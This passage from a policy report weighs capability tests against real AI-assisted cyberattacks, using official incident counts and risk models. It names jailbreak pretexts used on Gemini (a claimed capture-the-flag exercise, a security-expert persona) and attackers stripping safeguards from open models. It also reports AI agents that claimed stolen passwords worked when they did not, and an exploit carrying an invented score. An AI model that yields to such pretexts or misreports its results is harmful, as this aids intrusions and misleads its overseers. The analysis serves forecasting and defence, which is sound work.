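The high number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cases come from companies that chose to publish unusual attacks. Harmless agents also recover from errors and work unattended, so if a developer counted every "shared" rating, almost any good coding agent would set off a warning. The trigger would have to apply only to offensive work, and even then authorised security testers would set it off.

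The responses also don't all work against the same attackers. A developer can require approvals in its own products, but a criminal who runs an open model can remove them. The developer of an open model can't add monitoring or identity checks after publication, so it would have to test the model's ability to recover and to obtain computing power before deciding whether to publish it.

It would make sense to reserve the most drastic response, a halt in development, for agents that can pay for their own computing and continue without their operator, and to require it even if a person still chooses every victim. Such an agent has tripped two parts, and its developer may have no account to close. An agent that picks its own targets and launches exploits alone has also tripped two, but its developer may be able to stop it by closing one account. The number of tripped parts would therefore be a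 poor basis for a halt, since it is the same in both cases.

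## How well evaluations forecast real misuse

A developer that sets a capability threshold is in effect forecasting that attackers could do serious harm with a model that does well enough in certain tests. Test scores and reports of AI-run attacks have both risen steeply since August 2025, so the scores were useful for predicting the direction of the trend. They were much less useful for predicting when attacks would come, which models attackers would use and how often the attacks would succeed.

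### Scores, warnings and attacks in date order

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag hacking challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, and in December it said it was planning as though each new model could reach a High level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that OpenAI didn't say when to expect the first High model. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first, as a precaution.

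The warning came true within about two months. But it predicted only OpenAI's own rating, and the company trained the models, ran the tests and decided what counted as High. The warning's accuracy is therefore little evidence that the rating predicts attacks.

In the December warning, OpenAI also described High more loosely than in its framework. A model would qualify if it could "meaningfully assist with" complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems, whereas the framework refers to automating whole operations. Claude arguably met the looser description by September 2025, when spies used it against about 30 organisations, three months before OpenAI's warning.

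When Anthropic disclosed that campaign in November 2025, it wrote that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. That growth rate is hard to turn into a prediction about attacks. A model that already solves 60 percent of a set of puzzles can't double its score. If a model does solve twice as many puzzles as its predecessor, criminals using it might successfully attack ten times as many victims or no more than before, depending on which puzzles it newly solves.

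*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was more reassuring. It tested seven leading models on simulated attacks, some of which required chaining several flaws together or getting past security products. The models struggled with the complex scenarios, and none got past the defences. The paper concluded in October 2025 that current models did "not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". Anthropic had discovered the espionage campaign a month earlier but had not yet published anything about it.

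The test result may well have been right, since most of the intrusions in that campaign failed too. The conclusion drawn from it was weaker, because a group that attacks 30 organisations can succeed without beating good defences if a few of its targets have bad ones.

In April 2026, Sandra Joyce, Google's head of threat intelligence, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed, but that she expected to see them "very, very soon" (Mitchell 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Google reported exploit_agent less than seven months later.

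| Date | Tests, ratings and forecasts | Attacks and official counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on hacking challenges | Anthropic reports the extortion of at least 17 organisations |
| September 2025 | | Anthropic discovers the espionage campaign |
| October 2025 | Seven models fail to get past defences in PACEbench | |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76%; Anthropic reports a doubling in six months | Anthropic discloses the espionage campaign |
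| December 2025 | OpenAI warns that each new model could reach High | An attacker starts breaching Mexican government agencies |
| February 2026 | OpenAI first treats a model as High | The Mexican breaches end, after nine agencies |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview; Google says agentic mass attacks are not yet widely seen | The six-hour credential theft takes place between now and June |
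| May 2026 | | Google reports a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI declares Astra Critical | Britain later dates a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from this month |
| October 2026 | | Japan receives 830 breach reports in 16 days |
| November 2026 | Britain warns of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents | Google reports exploit_agent; Switzerland confirms its first agent attacks |
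| December 2026 | | The Swiss count reaches ten |

The left-hand column is more complete than the right because developers know when they ran a test, while attacks are often discovered months later or never. The credential theft may already have happened when Joyce said that such attacks were not widely seen, though she was describing a general pattern and the theft was a single operation.

### Official counts from autumn 2026

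Governments started publishing figures in the autumn, which helps because governments don't sell AI models. But they count different things, and only some of the figures establish that an AI was involved.

On 24 November, the British NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no number (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that the large number of newly discovered software flaws had not yet led to an observed rise in exploitation. The two statements may be compatible, because the NCSC says the autumn attackers used old weaknesses. If they are not, the rise had been under way for about two months before British officials described it.

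The Swiss figures changed twice in eight days. On 24 November, the Swiss NCSC said in its notice *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that the attackers had succeeded in every case it knew of. Two days later, the agency's director counted five attacks, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). By 2 December, the count was ten institutions attacked, three of them successfully, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026).

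The apparent success rate fell from 100 to 80 to 30 percent, probably because of who reported first. A company that has lost data is more likely to call the authorities than one whose firewall stopped the attack. The number of successes also fell, from four to three, so either the agency reclassified a case or the later count covers a different group of victims. Anyone who judged the danger of agents from the first notice would have badly overestimated it.

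Japan's figures are the largest, but their link to AI is the weakest. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission summarised recent data leaks through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). Companies filed 166 reports in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, so the daily average rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October.

The commission doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. The commission also warns that its figures are preliminary and that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes one November attack on KARTE, a customer-data service, that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each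 of them filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October.

Part of the Japanese rise may therefore come from attackers choosing suppliers that hold the data of hundreds of companies. The same article cites a private survey in which breaches at business cloud providers rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November. AI may have made such suppliers easier to attack, but a human gang could also have decided to target them without AI.

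| Country | What officials reported | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | "Marked rise" since September, no number | The agency says victims in several sectors reported attacks with AI frameworks |
| Switzerland | Ten institutions attacked, three successfully | The agency confirms it; one victim inferred automation from its logs |
| Italy | A "large number" of systems breached within hours | The national response team says it observed the cases firsthand |
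| Japan | 830 breach reports in 16 days | Suspected, not established |

The Swiss victim in the table is the university in Lugano, which lost data on about 8,000 users. Its operations director told the broadcaster SRF that the attack looked automated because the intruder had opened all the files at the same time. An ordinary script could also do that.

Italy's bulletin, as summarised by The Hacker News, describes agents running in parallel without human input and breaking into many systems in a few hours. This comes closest to what Joyce had said was not yet common but would come "very, very soon". If the Italian team is right, it came about seven months after she said that.

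The attacks increased in the autumn rather than the spring, and a new record on a hacking test doesn't seem to be the reason. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to freely available attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who illicitly resell access to commercial models). The Swiss agency says the number of attack agents accessible online has nearly doubled since October. OpenAI released Astra in September, but none of the agencies connects it with the attacks. A forecaster who watched only the best models' scores would probably have expected the increase earlier. Tracking free attack tools might have given roughly the right timing.

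### Where tests understated the danger

Attackers have mostly managed without the most capable models. In its cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable class, only on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. (The one misuse case that did involve that class was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's output.)

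None of these intrusions involved Anthropic's strongest models, so a threshold that applied only to those models would have covered none of them. Safeguards may be one reason, since Anthropic says those on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The public also couldn't use any model of that class for the first part of the period. Finally, Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and misuse of a better model might be harder to detect if the model needs fewer attempts.

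An even weaker model was enough for some malware. In May 2026, Google described PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, which decides where to tap. The model's score on a difficult hacking test would not have predicted this misuse, because finding a button on a screen is easy.

A more general problem with hacking contest scores is that they measure how hard a puzzle a model can solve, but attackers in Britain this autumn mostly used easy weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code and systems with no login. An agent is useful to these attackers because it can keep up the tedious work of checking thousands of places. Anthropic also argues that commentators focus on AI developing exploits, although the risk is more pronounced across all the stages of an attack.

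Developers also tend to test models with simpler tools than attackers use. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a Meta coding model, acknowledges that its hacking tests gave the model only basic command-line tools, although many real tasks depend on specialised software, memory and planning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had found. Google saw some attackers try a similar approach, experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contains more than 85,000 past cases of software flaws for the model to draw on when examining new code.

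The Meta report's "moderate" risk rating has another weakness. It is based on the model doing no better than other openly available models. That comparison is a sensible way to judge how much risk one more release would add, but it is not very reassuring if criminals are already attacking companies with cheap open models.

Several attackers got help from models by pretending to have a legitimate purpose. Mitchell reports that a China-based attacker told Gemini the work was a capture-the-flag exercise, and Google later updated its filters to block this. Other attackers told Gemini to act as a security expert. These tricks hardly affect measurements of ability, because testers usually try to remove refusals first, but they do affect any forecast that assumes the safeguards will hold. The capture-the-flag pretext is particularly difficult to handle because developers use the same kind of exercise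 to measure hacking ability, so a model has to help testers but refuse attackers who make very similar requests.

### Where tests overstated it

In many tests, no one is trying to stop the attacker. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios in December 2025 that the company was concerned about models' growing ability to work for long periods, but that brute-force attacks of this kind would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment. Evidence from 2026 partly supports him. According to Netzwoche, the attacks on both Swiss financial companies failed, as did five of the six on cantonal authorities. Martin reports that the NCSC considers the attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

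Matin's phrase "any defended environment" was too strong as a forecast. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face seven months later, and the company took two days to shut them out. Many organisations also have poor defences, so a prediction about defended ones covers only some of the likely victims.

Success is unusually easy to verify in contests, because finding the hidden flag solves the puzzle. On a real network, nothing confirms that a password is valuable or that a stolen database is genuine, so a model can more easily count a failure as a success. The 2025 spies had this problem when Claude reported passwords that didn't work.

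Invented results don't always stop an attack, though. The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May contained a made-up severity score, one of the signs that led Google to conclude with high confidence that an AI had helped to write it. The score was only a comment in the code, so it didn't protect potential victims. The attacker did need a valid username and password first, which limited the exploit. Google thinks it may have prevented the planned mass attack by finding the flaw and alerting the software's maker.

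A model can also score highly long before misuse becomes widespread. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent five months before Google said that agentic mass attacks were still not widely seen. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and those who already make good money with old methods have little reason to hurry. A forecast based on ability alone does not account for these delays.

### Turning scores into estimates of risk

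*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to particular threats, such as ransomware that runs by itself. Because there was so little data on AI-run attacks, it proposed asking experts to estimate the link, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for accidents at power plants.

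The most detailed attempt so far comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model combines four quantities, roughly like this:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these quantities for a world with little or no AI, using records of past attacks and expert review. They then estimated how the quantities would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of contest puzzles) and BountyBench. For one of the nine attacks, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the results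 for implausible values. A simulation then drew many random combinations from the estimates to produce a range for total damage.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. The increase was considerably larger for an AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones or the reverse.

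Small increases in each factor of a model like this multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 50 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four quantities by half, the damage rises by a factor of 1.5⁴, to about $51 million. A benchmark that measures only the chance of success would miss most of that increase.

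Errors multiply in the same way. If one expert thinks AI leaves the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack unchanged, and another thinks it triples each of them, their estimates of total damage can differ by a factor of 27. The experts in the study disagreed much more about these three quantities than about the chance of success, which can't exceed 100 percent. Their estimates also diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the method is least precise for the advanced models that developers most need to judge. The simulated experts were more confident than the human experts and predicted less total risk.

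Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will let critics identify where they disagree. Numbers make disagreements easier to find than a label such as "High", which two people can accept while imagining very different amounts of damage. But the study still links scores to damage through the opinions experts held in 2025, which can only be tested against later attacks.

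In the models, AI appears to help attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and doing damage at the end. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned, however, the most common use of AI was developing attack tools, which belongs to none of those stages. The models could still be right, because people may use AI most often where it is convenient but gain more from it elsewhere. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how much AI improved each stage of real attacks.

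*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, which link several uncertain facts and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. An invented example shows the basic calculation. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 20 percent chance of being able to run a certain kind of attack. A model with the ability passes their test 90 percent of the time, and one without it passes 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the answers were in its training data. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent. If investigators then report an attack that would be ten times as likely if the model had the ability as if it didn't, the probability rises to about 88 percent.

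In this example the incident report is much stronger evidence than the test, but only because the investigators could tell what the AI had done. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that incident reports rarely show this, since other changes might explain the same trend. If the attack would have been just as likely with a human running it, the incident report shouldn't change the estimate.

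All of this research tries to estimate risk before there is a track record. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the main benchmarks, still warned in July 2026 that their results are "not an estimate of real-world autonomous-cyber incident probability".

### How to test the forecasts

Testing whether evaluations predict misuse requires predictions written down before the attacks happen. Each should specify an event, a deadline, a probability and who will judge the outcome. Joyce's "very, very soon" has no deadline, and OpenAI warned in December only that models could reach High.

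British officials have come closer. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws and increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The events of autumn 2026 fit this well, but it was a safe prediction and didn't specify how large an increase would count. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) is bolder, forecasting AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. Switzerland had already confirmed attacks on operators of such infrastructure that same month, without major disruption. It is unclear whether the British forecast would count as correct if an agent stole email from a water company but never touched the pumps.

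A usable version might be: "By the end of 2027, at least three incident responders will each document an intrusion in which an AI agent interrupted an essential service in Britain for more than an hour." Forecasters could then receive a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent would score 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't, while a forecast of 60 percent would score 0.16 or 0.36. Over many forecasts, this rewards people who are confident only when they have reason to be. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) also contains projections to 2028 that can be checked against events.

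Judging how well evaluations forecast misuse would also require comparable incident reports. At a minimum, each report should give the dates of the attack and its discovery, the model used (if known), and whether the attack failed. It should identify the original attack, so that readers don't count one attack that affected 2,200 companies as 2,200 attacks. It should also grade the evidence that AI was involved, because a developer's logs are much stronger evidence than an impression that the intruder was fast.

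*RiskNet* (2026) shows that researchers can apply one set of labels to many cases. It classifies AI incidents from the news by intention, timing, who or what caused them, and type of harm. About 18 percent fall into a category that combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm, which is too broad to test a hacking threshold. Journalists also favour unusual cases and seldom include the technical details needed to judge them.

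The hardest part is counting the errors, because two of the four possible outcomes are ambiguous.

| | Attackers used the model in a serious intrusion | No known serious misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer had rated it dangerous | Correct warning | False alarm, or the safeguards worked |
| Developer had not rated it dangerous | Miss | Correct, or nobody noticed |

This table does not yet contain enough data to calculate how well evaluations forecast misuse. OpenAI has published the clearest ratings, but most of the detailed reports of misuse involve Claude, and Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold to compare them with. OpenAI may have underrated GPT-4.1, which the attacker in Mexico used alongside Claude Code in a campaign that began about two months before OpenAI first treated a model as High. But GPT-4.1 may have contributed little to the attack, and a model can be useful to a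 criminal without removing the bottlenecks that OpenAI's definition of High describes.

When a model with a high score is rarely misused, the evaluation may have raised a false alarm, or the model's safeguards may have worked. Open models could help to tell these apart, because attackers can remove their safeguards. Evaluators could record each open model's score on the day it is released, predict how many documented attacks will involve it within a year, and then count those attacks. If models with high scores turn up in attacks no more often than cheap models with low scores, developers should base their thresholds on something other than these scores.
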